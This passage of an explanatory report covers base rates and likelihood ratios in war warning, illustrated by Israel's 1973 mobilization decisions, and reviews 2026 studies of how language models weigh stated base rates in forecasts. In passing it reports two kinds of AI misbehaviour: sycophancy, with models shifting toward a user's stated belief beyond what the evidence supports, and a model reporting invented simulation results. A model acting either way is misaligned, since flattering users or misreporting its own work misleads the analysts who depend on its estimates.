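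Accepting the 99% means treating the base rate as nearly irrelevant. Moving from 19% to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of 422. Evidence that strong would also raise a prior of 8% to 97% and one of 42% to more than 99%, so the choice of reference class would hardly matter. There is a good case for letting this happen. A base rate stands in for what the analyst does not know about the present crisis, so it should matter less as the analyst learns more, and it is no longer needed once tanks have crossed the canal.

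The case against is that a ratio of 422 is hard to justify. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of quiet crises in which the same evidence appears, so that share would have to be no more than 1 in 422. In April, Marwan had already sent the code word for imminent war and said that fighting would begin in mid-May, but it did not. If warnings like his appear in even 5% of the crises that pass quietly, the ratio is at most 20 and the probability at most 82%. Rao warns about analysts who leap from dramatic headlines to dramatic conclusions. Such analysts notice how well the evidence fits an attack but do not ask how often it appears when no attack follows.

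A very low prior can do as much damage as ignoring the prior. At the end of 1972, Israeli military intelligence wrote that the probability of Egypt trying to cross the canal was "close to zero", according to Brookings' *Enigma*. If that meant 0.1%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have raised it only to 2%. The service gave the evidence even less weight than that. It was sure that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose, so it explained away one warning after another. Zlotnick had described this mistake three years earlier, using Cuban refugees' reports of missiles as an example. An analyst who disbelieves a report because it supports an unlikely hypothesis has let the prior affect the likelihood ratio, and the report can no longer change the estimate.

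Evidence about a single case should outweigh the base rate when we know that such evidence hardly ever appears in crises that end peacefully. The airliners look like better evidence of this kind than the code word, because Marwan had used the code word before, while an ordinary exercise gives a national airline no reason to leave its passengers in Munich.

### When a precaution is worth taking

For many decisions it makes no difference whether the right figure is 82% or 99%. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *C* the cost of a precaution such as calling up reserves, and *L* the loss it would avert if the attack came. A government that takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. One that does not take it loses an extra *L* with probability *p*, which averages out at *pL*. The precaution is worth taking when

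*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C/L*

At a probability of 19%, a precaution is worth taking if it would avert a loss more than 5.3 times its cost. At 48%, the loss need only be more than 2.1 times the cost. If a call-up costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100, the threshold is 10%, and the government in the first example should have called up its reserves before it heard about the trucks. If the call-up costs 30, the threshold is 30%, and the government should have called them up only after it heard about the trucks. *L* is only the damage that the precaution would prevent, which may be much less than the war's total damage.

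A government that follows this rule will have many false alarms. When the chance of attack really is 10%, nine in ten call-ups will turn out to have been unnecessary, but all ten were still good decisions if the threshold is below 10%.

The rule assumes that the precaution does not change the chance of attack, but mobilizing can raise or lower it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack would mean a loss of 100 for an unprepared country and 40 for a prepared one, and that preparing means a loss of 5 whether or not an attack comes. If the chance of attack is 19% either way, the expected loss is 19 from doing nothing and 5 + (0.19 × 40), or 12.6, from preparing, so preparing is better. But if the call-up makes a frightened rival more likely to strike first, and the chance of attack rises to 40%, the expected loss from preparing is 5 + (0.40 × 40), or 21, and doing nothing would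 have been better. The same is true whenever preparing raises the chance above 35%. If the call-up instead deters the rival and the chance falls to 10%, the expected loss from preparing is only 9.

The base rate does not supply that second probability, and ordinary updating can move the odds in the wrong direction. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow not to put missiles in Cuba, hoping to lower the odds that it would. An analyst updating mechanically would raise those odds, because presidents issue such warnings more often when missiles are on the way. Zlotnick advised analysts to handle news of this sort by asking what the odds would be now if they had been even before it. The answer serves as the likelihood ratio. A government can ask the same question when judging how a rival will interpret its call-up.

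Ynetnews' *Kissinger's message* describes an American intelligence report from the day before the 1973 war. The report considered how Syrian worries might lead to a deployment, the deployment to an Israeli response, and the exchange to a war that nobody wanted. Such spirals are possible, but Egypt and Syria had already chosen the date of their attack.

### Israel in May and October 1973

Israel had to make this kind of decision twice in six months. After Marwan's warning in April, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told the government that the likelihood of Egypt opening fire in May was "very small" (Shalom 2024, from the record of the meeting). According to Brookings, the army still called up some reservists and moved a few units forward. Egypt did not attack in May.

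Many people in Israel and the West came to believe that these measures had deterred Egypt. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this, using the minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring and that the army had mobilized the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If the measures did deter Egypt, Zeira's estimate looked right only because the army had not relied on it. If the paper's account is correct, his estimate was right and the mobilization was not a response to a false alarm.

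The spring buildup had passed without war, and that precedent misled Israeli intelligence in the autumn. On 3 October Zeira's head of research, Aryeh Shalev, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Egyptian buildup was an exercise, reminded her that his service had been right in May, and again judged the risk to be low. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* confirms that the Egyptian buildup was similar to the one in May. The Syrian buildup was much larger than in the spring, with 850 tanks forward instead of 250 and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles instead of 2. A single buildup that passes without war is weak evidence about the next one, and the May precedent did not match the situation on the Syrian front.

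Americans made much the same mistake. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) recalls that Sadat had "cried wolf" for two years and that the maneuvers looked like those of earlier years. The agency had pointed out in its May estimate that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences and not in the hope of winning. That should have weakened the argument that the prospect of defeat would deter Egypt.

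Israel Tal, the Israeli army's deputy chief of staff, argued from the stakes instead. He wanted to reinforce the Egyptian front and call up reserves. He told the chief of staff, David Elazar, that an unnecessary call-up would waste money and inconvenience people over a holiday, but that Israel would face disaster if he was right and the army had done nothing. This is the cost–loss rule in words. It can justify a call-up even when war is unlikely, but applying it requires a numerical probability rather than a word like "low". If the probability of war is 5%, a call-up is worth ordering if it would avert a loss more than 20 times its cost. At 1%, the loss averted must be more than 100 times the cost.

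Elazar took partial precautions. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira thought war extremely unlikely, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. An alert requires little, so a small probability of war can justify it. But reservists made up about 80% of the ground forces and needed at least 48 hours to mobilize, and the definite warning came only ten hours before the fighting, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. Waiting had produced much better evidence, but it had also reduced what a call-up could still achieve, so the probability of war needed to justify one was rising along with the estimated probability.

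On the morning of 6 October Elazar asked for full mobilization and a pre-emptive air strike. Meir approved a partial call-up. She was now nearly certain that war would begin within hours, but she still refused the strike because she feared that the United States would not support Israel if it fired first.

The war killed 2,656 Israelis and wounded 7,250. An earlier call-up would presumably have prevented some of these casualties. In the rule, *L* should be the number prevented, which nobody knows.

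Marwan had suggested a precaution that didn't require calling up reservists. He thought that news reports proving that Israel knew the plan and was ready might still stop the attack, and the head of the Mossad proposed considering it. If the reports had stopped the attack, Israeli analysts would have remembered October 1973 as the second time that year that Marwan had warned of a war that never came.

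## Whether language models neglect the base rates they are given

An analyst tells a language model that 19% of similar past crises reached serious fighting, and that the rival's army is requisitioning civilian trucks. Using the likelihood ratio of 4 assumed earlier for the trucks, the model should put the chance of serious fighting at 48%. In experiments published in 2026, small models that had to answer immediately gave a stated base rate between 6% and almost 400% of its proper weight. Newer models that reason before they answer came close to the right figure, but the problems they were given supplied every number they needed.

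### What counts as neglect

A wrong answer about the trucks can come from several different mistakes.

| What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Uses the base rate correctly | 48% |
| Ignores the rate and starts from even odds | 80% |
| Gives the rate's log-odds half their proper weight | 66% |
| Gives the rate's log-odds twice their proper weight | 18% |
| Repeats the rate and ignores the trucks | 19% |
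| Never receives the rate and assumes 60% | 86% |

The 80% and the 66% are both base-rate neglect, which includes underweighting the rate as well as ignoring it. The 18% is overuse of the rate. The 19% may be a case of *anchoring*, in which a number pulls an estimate towards it just because someone mentioned it, even if it is irrelevant. In the last row, the model may be reasoning well from a bad starting point, and telling it the rate should fix the problem.

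One answer cannot separate these mistakes, as the 18% and the 19% show. An experimenter has to change the stated rate, leave everything else alone and see how far the answer moves. The *sensitivity* to the base rate is then

sensitivity = change in the model's log-odds ÷ change in the stated prior log-odds

A sensitivity of 1 is correct, a lower value means the model neglects the base rate, and a higher value means it overuses it. Suppose the analyst raises the stated rate from 19% to 42%. The prior log-odds rise by 1.13, and the right answer about the trucks rises from 48% to 74%. If a model's answer rises from 48% to only 60%, its log-odds have risen by 0.47, so its sensitivity is 0.47/1.13, or about 0.4. A model that simply repeats the stated rate also has a sensitivity of 1, so the answers must be checked for accuracy too.

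### The experiments on people

Most tests of whether language models neglect base rates copy experiments psychologists designed for people. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told one group of participants that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Both groups then estimated the chance that a particular person was an engineer. The odds should have differed between the groups by a factor of 5.4, but the average answers were about 50% and 55%, a sensitivity of roughly 0.12. Participants answered around 50% even when a sketch contained no useful information, although people who saw no sketch used the proportions correctly.

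Maya Bar-Hillel argued in 1980 that people ignore a base rate when it seems less relevant than the evidence about the case. In a problem she studied, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a blue cab caused an accident. The chance that the cab was blue is 41%, but the most common answer is 80%. People do better when the rate seems to help explain the accident, such as when they are told that green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents. Someone looking at a satellite photograph may likewise think a count of crises since 1945 is less relevant than the photograph.

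Jonathan Koehler objected in a 1996 review that people seldom ignore base rates altogether, and that the standard problems assume the base rate is known and clearly applies to the case. Outside the laboratory, often neither is true. An analyst who doubts that the 19% rate applies to a particular border has a reason to give it less weight.

In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people solved such problems more often when the problems used *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases rather than percentages. The share of correct answers rose from 16% to 46%. The earlier count for the trucks, in which 76 of the 157 crises with trucks reached serious fighting, was in this form. Those counts already include the base rate, so nobody can leave it out, and the only step left is to divide 76 by 157.

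### Models that answer without reasoning

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured how far a stated base rate moved the judgments of six small open-weight models (4 to 12 billion parameters), whose developers publish the trained networks. Laubrock compared each pretrained model, which had mainly learned to predict text, with its *post-trained* version, which further training had turned into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and the prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so a Bayesian reader would raise the log-odds that each text came from an AI by 2.77.

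The pretrained models raised theirs by 0.18 to 1.40, with sensitivities of 0.06 to 0.51. After post-training, five of the six overshot, with shifts of 3.67 to 10.93 and sensitivities of 1.3 to 3.9. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, at 0.42 before and 0.44 after. In the truck example, a sensitivity of 0.06 would give 79% instead of the correct 48%, and one of 3.9 would give about 1%. Rates of attack are usually below one half, so overusing them pushes the estimate towards peace, which is probably the worse mistake for a warning analyst.

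Laubrock also repeated the test on three of the models with a sentence that named the human share first. This sentence contained the same information as the original, but the post-trained Gemma 3 4B used the rate about half as strongly when given it.

| Model | Pretrained, human share first | Post-trained, human share first | Post-trained, AI share first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
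| OLMo 2 7B | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Some of the overshoot is general overconfidence, because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds about everything, including differences between the texts. Measured against that spread, the base rate moved the pretrained models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the post-trained ones by 2.0 to 5.3, a much smaller gap than in raw log-odds. Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point, not a standard every sensible judge must meet, since a judge in a changing environment may have good reason to discount a stated rate.

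An ideal reader would apply the same shift to every text. The pretrained models nearly did, but the post-trained models' shifts varied a good deal from text to text. A model's average sensitivity could therefore be near 1 even if it neglected the base rate in some cases and overused it in others.

A yes-or-no question can completely hide the effect of a base rate. In 24 of Laubrock's 72 comparisons, the model gave the same verdict on nearly every text whether the prompt put the AI share at 20% or 80%. An analyst who asks a model only whether an attack is coming might conclude that the base rate made no difference, even if it changed the model's probability without moving it past 50%.

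All these figures come from next-word probabilities, with no reasoning beforehand. For models that normally reason first, Laubrock left the reasoning section empty, so OLMo 3 Think answered without the reasoning its developers had trained it to do.

### Models that reason first

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave newly written versions of the textbook problem to six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each problem stated a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and described a test. For a test that detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, the correct answers at those base rates are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. Someone who neglected the base rate would answer 90% each time. From the 1% problem to the 30% problem, the log-odds of the base rate and of the correct answer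 both rise by 3.75.

Jhang wanted to test whether asking language models for several estimates would correct base-rate neglect. When asked for a single estimate, the models had sensitivities close to 1 and small errors. The trial runs showed so little neglect that Jhang dropped the confirmatory tests.

In a second experiment, Jhang wrote similar problems as stories and asked for one estimate. Models with their reasoning switched off did worse on these, with an average error of 11 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B, 16 for GPT-4o mini, 24 for Nemotron 3.5 and 26 for Qwen3 8B. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which did reason, was off by less than a tenth of a point. Some of the error came from the experiment's use of odd answer scales, such as 0 to 13, but Qwen3 8B did even worse on the ordinary percentage scale, with an average error of 37 points.

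Qwen3 8B had done well on the first set of problems, where the instructions left room for working above the final line, so the story form may be only part of the cause of its mistakes. Across the answer formats, 14 of its 32 percentage answers to the stories mistakenly repeated one of the three percentages in the text. Such an answer looks like complete neglect of the base rate if it repeats the test's detection rate, or of the test if it repeats the base rate, but the model may simply have copied a number from the text.

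In a later test of four models, Jhang found that asking the models to work through the arithmetic step by step cut the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8. Asking for several candidate answers with weights raised it to 10.5.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on much less familiar material. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein, made up all the names, and gave models a prior for each class and the exact probabilities linking classes to laboratory results. A model then chose experiments one at a time and updated after each result. Without reasoning, the models often identified the most likely protein class but gave it far too much or too little probability. By the end, they put over 30 points less probability on the true class than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer open-weight models computed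 nearly exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout.

Reasoning alone was not enough for problems with no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one and sometimes reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, its error fell almost to zero. For the same reason, a model that has to combine a base rate with dozens of overlapping reports should probably be able to run code.

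### How much evidence a stated rate is worth

New evidence should shift a base rate of 19% from 64 cases less than one from 8 cases, but a model can use the percentage without giving the right weight to the number of cases. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave nine open-weight models a record of earlier tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, and then added 16 new tosses. From how far each model's estimate moved, they inferred how many tosses' worth of weight it had given the earlier record. A Bayesian would give a record of 64 tosses the full weight of 64 tosses in either format.

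The models treated the list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as worth 9 to 151. Models with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion. The wording of the question also mattered when the prompt stated a rate without counts. With one wording, a model kept that rate whatever it saw next, but with another that had the same correct answer, it treated the rate as worth 54 tosses.

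In an invented example, 12 of 64 past buildups ended in attack, and a researcher then adds 16 new cases, 8 of which ended in attack. The pooled rate is 20 in 80, or 25%. A model that counted the first 64 cases as only 9 would estimate 39%, and one that counted them as 151 would estimate 22%.

Three of the models did much better when they reasoned first. They added the new counts to the old ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. They then gave the 64 earlier tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether these were presented as a summary or a list. Among commercial models, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms close to the full weight of 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

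### Tests that measure something else

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, studied base rates that the models estimated themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now several generations old, read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then learned that one of the two had performed surgery and estimated again. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery, so that the researchers could compare each model's final answer with the one its own estimates implied. Each model completed 420 sessions, and 294 people had done the same task in an earlier study.

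The answers were close to Bayesian, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the models used their base rates. In at least 99% of the sessions, the models answered that no nurse ever performs surgery. If that is true, the surgery proves that the person is the doctor, whatever the starting probability. A model could therefore pass without using its own base rate, or fall short despite using it. Claude's answers also depended heavily on the order of the questions. When the questions about surgery came first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%, but when they came last, its median answer was 95%. The order changed GPT-4o's answers almost as much, and people's answers less.

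In a second experiment, the models solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, then answered unrelated trivia questions. Next, they read about a stranger who had heard that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated the stranger's intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice from 1 to 7. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used base rates in the same way.

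The charge does not quite fit the surgery case. If only doctors perform surgery, as the same models had said in the first experiment, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and the stranger was wrong. The charge fits better in a pilot study about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. People who are not butchers sometimes carve a pig, so the share of men in the trade matters there, but both models still rated the stranger harshly. A model might react similarly to a base rate for a named country if the rate reads like a prejudice about that country, but this is a guess, since none of these scenarios involved states.

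Scores from batteries of bias tests are harder still to interpret because they combine different errors. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CogBias* that judgment biases shifted the answers of three older models by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. These figures pool base-rate items with items on anchoring, sunk costs and preference for the status quo. A warning about bias is also a poor substitute for a calculation, since telling the models that mental shortcuts can mislead made their judgments slightly worse.

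Base-rate neglect is also easy to confuse with the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. The best-known test of that fallacy describes Linda, an outspoken woman with a history of political activism, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The problem states no base rate, and the second answer is wrong whatever share of women are bank tellers, so a battery that uses Linda to test for base-rate neglect measures the conjunction fallacy instead. Jhang distinguished the two errors and found that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash handled base rates almost perfectly, but rated a combined statement 2.3 to 3.4 points higher relative to one of its parts when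 the questions came in separate conversations than when they came together.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models ten questions about beliefs, drawn from classic psychology experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. That fits the improvement seen elsewhere, but all three models date from 2023 and 2024. Marking answers as rational or not also doesn't show whether a model gave a base rate 90% of its proper weight or 10%.

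### Why textbook success may not carry over

A textbook problem supplies the numbers that are hardest to estimate, which are how often the test is right and how often it gives a false alarm. A warning analyst has to estimate how often armies requisition trucks before an attack and how often they do so otherwise, and a vivid report makes the first question much easier to think about than the second. A model that puts the likelihood ratio at 17 instead of 4 will answer 80%, the same answer it would give if it used a ratio of 4 and ignored the 19% base rate.

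Telling that model to use base rates would not help, because it already does. Its sensitivity is 1, so if the stated rate rose to 42%, its log-odds would rise by the correct 1.13. Varying the stated rate reveals neglect, but to detect an exaggerated likelihood ratio, the analyst has to ask for the two probabilities behind it and compare them with past cases.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, provide a way to check some of this when nobody knows the right answer. They ask a model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the outcome happens and if it does not, and its posterior. They then use the first three answers to calculate what the posterior should have been. This can detect a model that ignores its own prior, but not one that overstates the evidence from the trucks and then calculates correctly.

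Atwell and colleagues used the method to study *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. They found that models moved towards a user's stated belief more than the belief's value as evidence could explain. If an analyst supplies a base rate and mentions expecting an attack, the model's answer may therefore reflect the expectation as well as the rate.

The order of the evidence can also distort a model's judgment. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which models heard evidence over several rounds and then decided whether to convict. They discounted weak later evidence that contradicted a strong early signal, and they still departed from Bayes' rule when the prompt told them to follow it. A model could make the same error with a warning file that opens with an alarming photograph and continues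 with weaker signs of peace, such as officers going on leave.

Splitting the work between conversations also risks inconsistent probabilities. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether each set of answers was consistent. Giving two mutually exclusive outcomes 60% and 50%, for example, is not. When the questions came in separate conversations, more than half of the sets were inconsistent for almost every model and type of test. When they came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were inconsistent in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B's in one case out of 30. The base rate and the evidence about the case should therefore be in the same conversation.

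Koehler's objection makes even a measured sensitivity harder to judge in a real case. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the 19% applies to this border, and would otherwise use 42%. The analyst should start from about 31%, and that estimate should move only about half as much as the stated rate does. A model that weighted the stated rate the same way would correctly show a sensitivity well below 1. Experimenters can call this shortfall neglect only if they have told the model how closely the past cases match the present one.

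## Ways of giving a language model base rates

An analyst can state a base rate in the instructions, ask the model to recall one, or let the model count cases in a dataset. How well the past cases behind the rate match the present one depends on who chose them.

| Method | Who chooses the reference class | What can go wrong | What a human can audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model, often without naming it | The model invents or misremembers the figure | The answer, and any cases the model names |
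| Stated rate | The person who writes the instructions | Nobody examines the figure, or it fits a different question | The figure, its source, and how far the answer moves when the figure changes |
| Count | The model, within the dataset's categories | The model searches until it finds convenient cases | The query, the list of cases, and a log of earlier queries |

### Asking the model to recall a rate

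An analyst can ask the model how often similar moves led to an attack. The model decides what counts as similar, produces a percentage from memory, and adjusts it for the case at hand. If it answers that 15% of border buildups ended in attack, the figure may come from a published count or a newspaper column, or it may have no source. Asking for the cases helps a little, because a human can check that each one happened. But people write far more about invasions than about troops who went home, so the share of attacks in a list from memory will probably be too high.

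*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) includes the log of an agent forecasting whether WorldAtlas.com, a reference website, would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After one search, the agent noted that renaming attempts usually fail, put the base rate below 1%, and cut its estimate from 50% to 5%. It then found that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and raised its estimate to 65%. Its final estimate was 28%, and the website did not make the change in time. The log contains no count of past renaming attempts to support the 1% figure, and such attempts were a poor comparison because few have had a presidential order behind them.

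*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking for a base rate makes forecasts more accurate. The researchers gave 100 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each changed one thing. "Base Rate First" asked the model for the historical frequency of similar events and told it to adjust from there. "Frequency-Based Reasoning" drew on the same idea.

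The measure of accuracy was the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score from the control |
|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 |
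| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 |

An improvement of 0.011 is slightly more than a forecaster gains by answering 45% instead of 46% about an event that does not happen. None of the three improvements in the table was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The paper gives a corrected p-value of 0.77 for each, but its other figures suggest that the researchers applied the correction twice. Applying it once gives 0.13 for Frequency-Based Reasoning and 0.25 for Base Rate First, which is still weak evidence. Both prompts did significantly better than the control in a simpler analysis, but that analysis treated nearly 400 forecasts as independent even though they came from the same 100 questions and four models. The main analysis is therefore more reliable.

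Even the small gains may have little to do with history. The five prompts with the lowest average forecasts, including both base-rate prompts, all scored better than the control, and the five with the highest averages all scored worse. Perhaps the models' forecasts were too high for this set of questions, so anything that lowered them helped. A prompt that lowers every forecast would be a poor tool for warning of an attack.

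Only two prompts had a significant effect in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. One of them, Bayesian Reasoning, also produced more extreme forecasts, which were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts and added OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining the two base-rate prompts changed the Brier score by −0.004, and combining Base Rate First with step-by-step reasoning changed it by 0.000. No combination reliably improved the score. One prompt significantly worsened it (+0.023). That prompt had the model state odds, revise them under several conditions, and then give final odds. The analysis pooled all six models, so it does not show whether the reasoning models benefited from base rates.

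These results come from 2024 models that could not look anything up. A base rate could also add little on many of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later. The question of whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of 2024 was closer to the problems analysts work on.

### Forecasting agents that start with the outside view

Developers of newer agents have made a base rate part of the routine anyway. Taking the *outside view* means starting from how cases of a kind usually turn out, before looking at the details. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, told 12 models to do this first when forecasting 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. They also supplied a formula for turning a historical count into a probability. If an event happened *k* times in *n* years and *t* years remain, the chance of at least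 one more is

1 − e^(−*kt*/*n*)

In a hypothetical example, two attacks across a border in 40 years give a chance of 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5%, of another in the next six months. This is the risk in an ordinary half-year. It would be far too low a starting point if troops were already massing, when the analyst needs the share of past buildups that ended in attack.

The agents with research tools also had instructions to skip any calculation whose inputs they would have to invent. The rule is sensible, but the news archive they could search began in March 2025, so an agent that needed a count of wars since 1945 had to rely on memory or find the count in a recent article.

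All 12 models forecast better with search, full articles and code than without them. But every setting, even the one without tools, included the outside-view step, so the experiment cannot show whether the step helped. The published totals of tool use combine code runs with searches, so readers cannot tell how often the agents calculated anything.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the outside-view step while training an open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air, on the outcomes of past events. Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. The paper's ablations, which change one component to measure its effect, covered the number of forecast dates per event, the agent's memory and the scaling of rewards, but none removed the outside view.

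The untrained model scored 0.671 when run inside an adapted version of Murphy's agent, which keeps a base rate in its running notes as an anchor. That setup also kept notes on the evidence and averaged four forecasts, and either could explain the gain.

### Stating a rate in the instructions

In this approach, a person chooses the reference class, looks up its base rate and writes it into the prompt, and the model combines it with the evidence. The main danger is that nobody examines the rate. Someone who expects an attack could supply the 69% rate for crises in which leaders saw a threat to the state's existence, and the model could then calculate correctly from a badly chosen number. But a stated rate is easy to check if the prompt includes its source. The analyst can also rerun the question with a different rate to see how much the model's answer changes.

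Murphy came closest to testing this method with a modern agent. Some ForecastBench questions come from datasets, such as whether violence will increase in a country according to ACLED, a project that records political violence. Murphy calculated how often each type of question had resolved "yes" and gave the agent that rate, which was 23% for any increase in the ACLED counts and 0% for a tenfold spike. The rates had a negligible effect on the agent's accuracy, though the paper gives no figure. Murphy's explanation is that the agent found better data by searching.

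Submitting the base rates as forecasts, without a language model, gave a Brier score of about 0.17 on the dataset questions, and the full agent scored about 0.14. The rates alone therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the agent's improvement over always answering 50%.

For many of the questions in Murphy's test, the agent could look up the recent history of the same share price or economic series. An analyst watching a border has no such series, and may have hundreds of reports on troop movements but nothing about how earlier buildups ended. A stated base rate could therefore add more there than it did in Murphy's test. This is an inference from how the questions differ, and the experiment does not settle it.

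Murphy's agent did use a number in its prompt when that number was informative enough. Giving it the crowd's current forecast on prediction market questions substantially improved its accuracy. But a crowd forecast reflects the latest news, which a historical rate cannot do.

Murphy also tried to make the updating more explicit. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. Murphy treated the ratio of the two ratings as a likelihood ratio and used Bayes' rule to combine these ratios with a prior, which was the market price if there was one and 50% otherwise. On 80 questions, the prior alone had a Brier score of about 0.136, and the best version of the Bayesian method scored 0.117. The agent's own running judgment did better than both, at 0.088.

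The best version worked only after Murphy multiplied each ratio's logarithm by 0.35, because successive searches return overlapping evidence. This turns a ratio of 4 into about 1.6, and is the same correction as Zlotnick's reliability rating. Murphy chose the 0.35 using the same 80 questions, so even the 0.117 makes the method look better than it is. Asking a model directly for the ratio did worse still, since its answers were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

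The results of Bayes' rule depend on the likelihoods put into it, so these failures are not a fault in the rule. It is safer to give the model the base rate, let it judge the case as a whole, and then ask for its likelihoods to check for exaggeration.

### Letting the model count cases

An agent needs data on individual military moves to count cases, but the ICB's codes for whole crises don't separate one move from the next. *What is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) breaks 475 ICB crises into individual events and records who did what to whom, when and where. Human coders produced the main dataset, ICBe, and language models produced an extension, ICBeLLM.

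ICBe has separate codes for raising an alert, mobilizing, deploying to an area, holding an exercise and making a show of force. It also codes the reverse moves, such as demobilizing, ending an exercise and withdrawing, so an agent can check whether the troops went home. Some events include details such as the number of troops.

The coding works sentence by sentence through a written history of each crisis. According to *ICBeLLM* (2024), which describes the machine coding, a sentence can contribute up to three events, each something an actor thought, said or did. For example, the invented sentence "Fearing invasion, the government warned its neighbor and called up its reserves" could yield one event of each kind.

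Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a state that deployed troops against a rival attacked that rival within 90 days. An agent could find out as follows:

1. Select the crises that began after 1945.
2. In each one, find the first deployment against a rival that came before anyone used force.
3. Check whether the same state attacked, invaded or bombarded the same rival in the next 90 days.
4. Count each crisis once, and list by name those with an attack and those without.
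5. Report both totals, and any crises left out because a date or an actor was missing.

Such a count would improve on the 19% by identifying the side that attacked, applying a fixed time limit, and including buildups that began mid-crisis. Douglass and colleagues instead used the data to measure whether an action tends to shorten or lengthen a crisis. A short crisis can still end in an invasion, so their results can't replace the count.

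The agent has to count crises rather than events, because a mobilization that a historian described in three sentences may appear as three events. Any troop movement the historian left out is missing from the data. Like the ICB data, ICBe also suffers from hindsight in the written histories and has no record of buildups that never caused a crisis.

An agent's query can also return the wrong base rate. In an invented example, deployments preceded 30 of 40 attacks (75%), but there were 200 deployments in total, so only 15% of deployments were followed by an attack. An agent that started from the attacks would report 75% instead of 15%.

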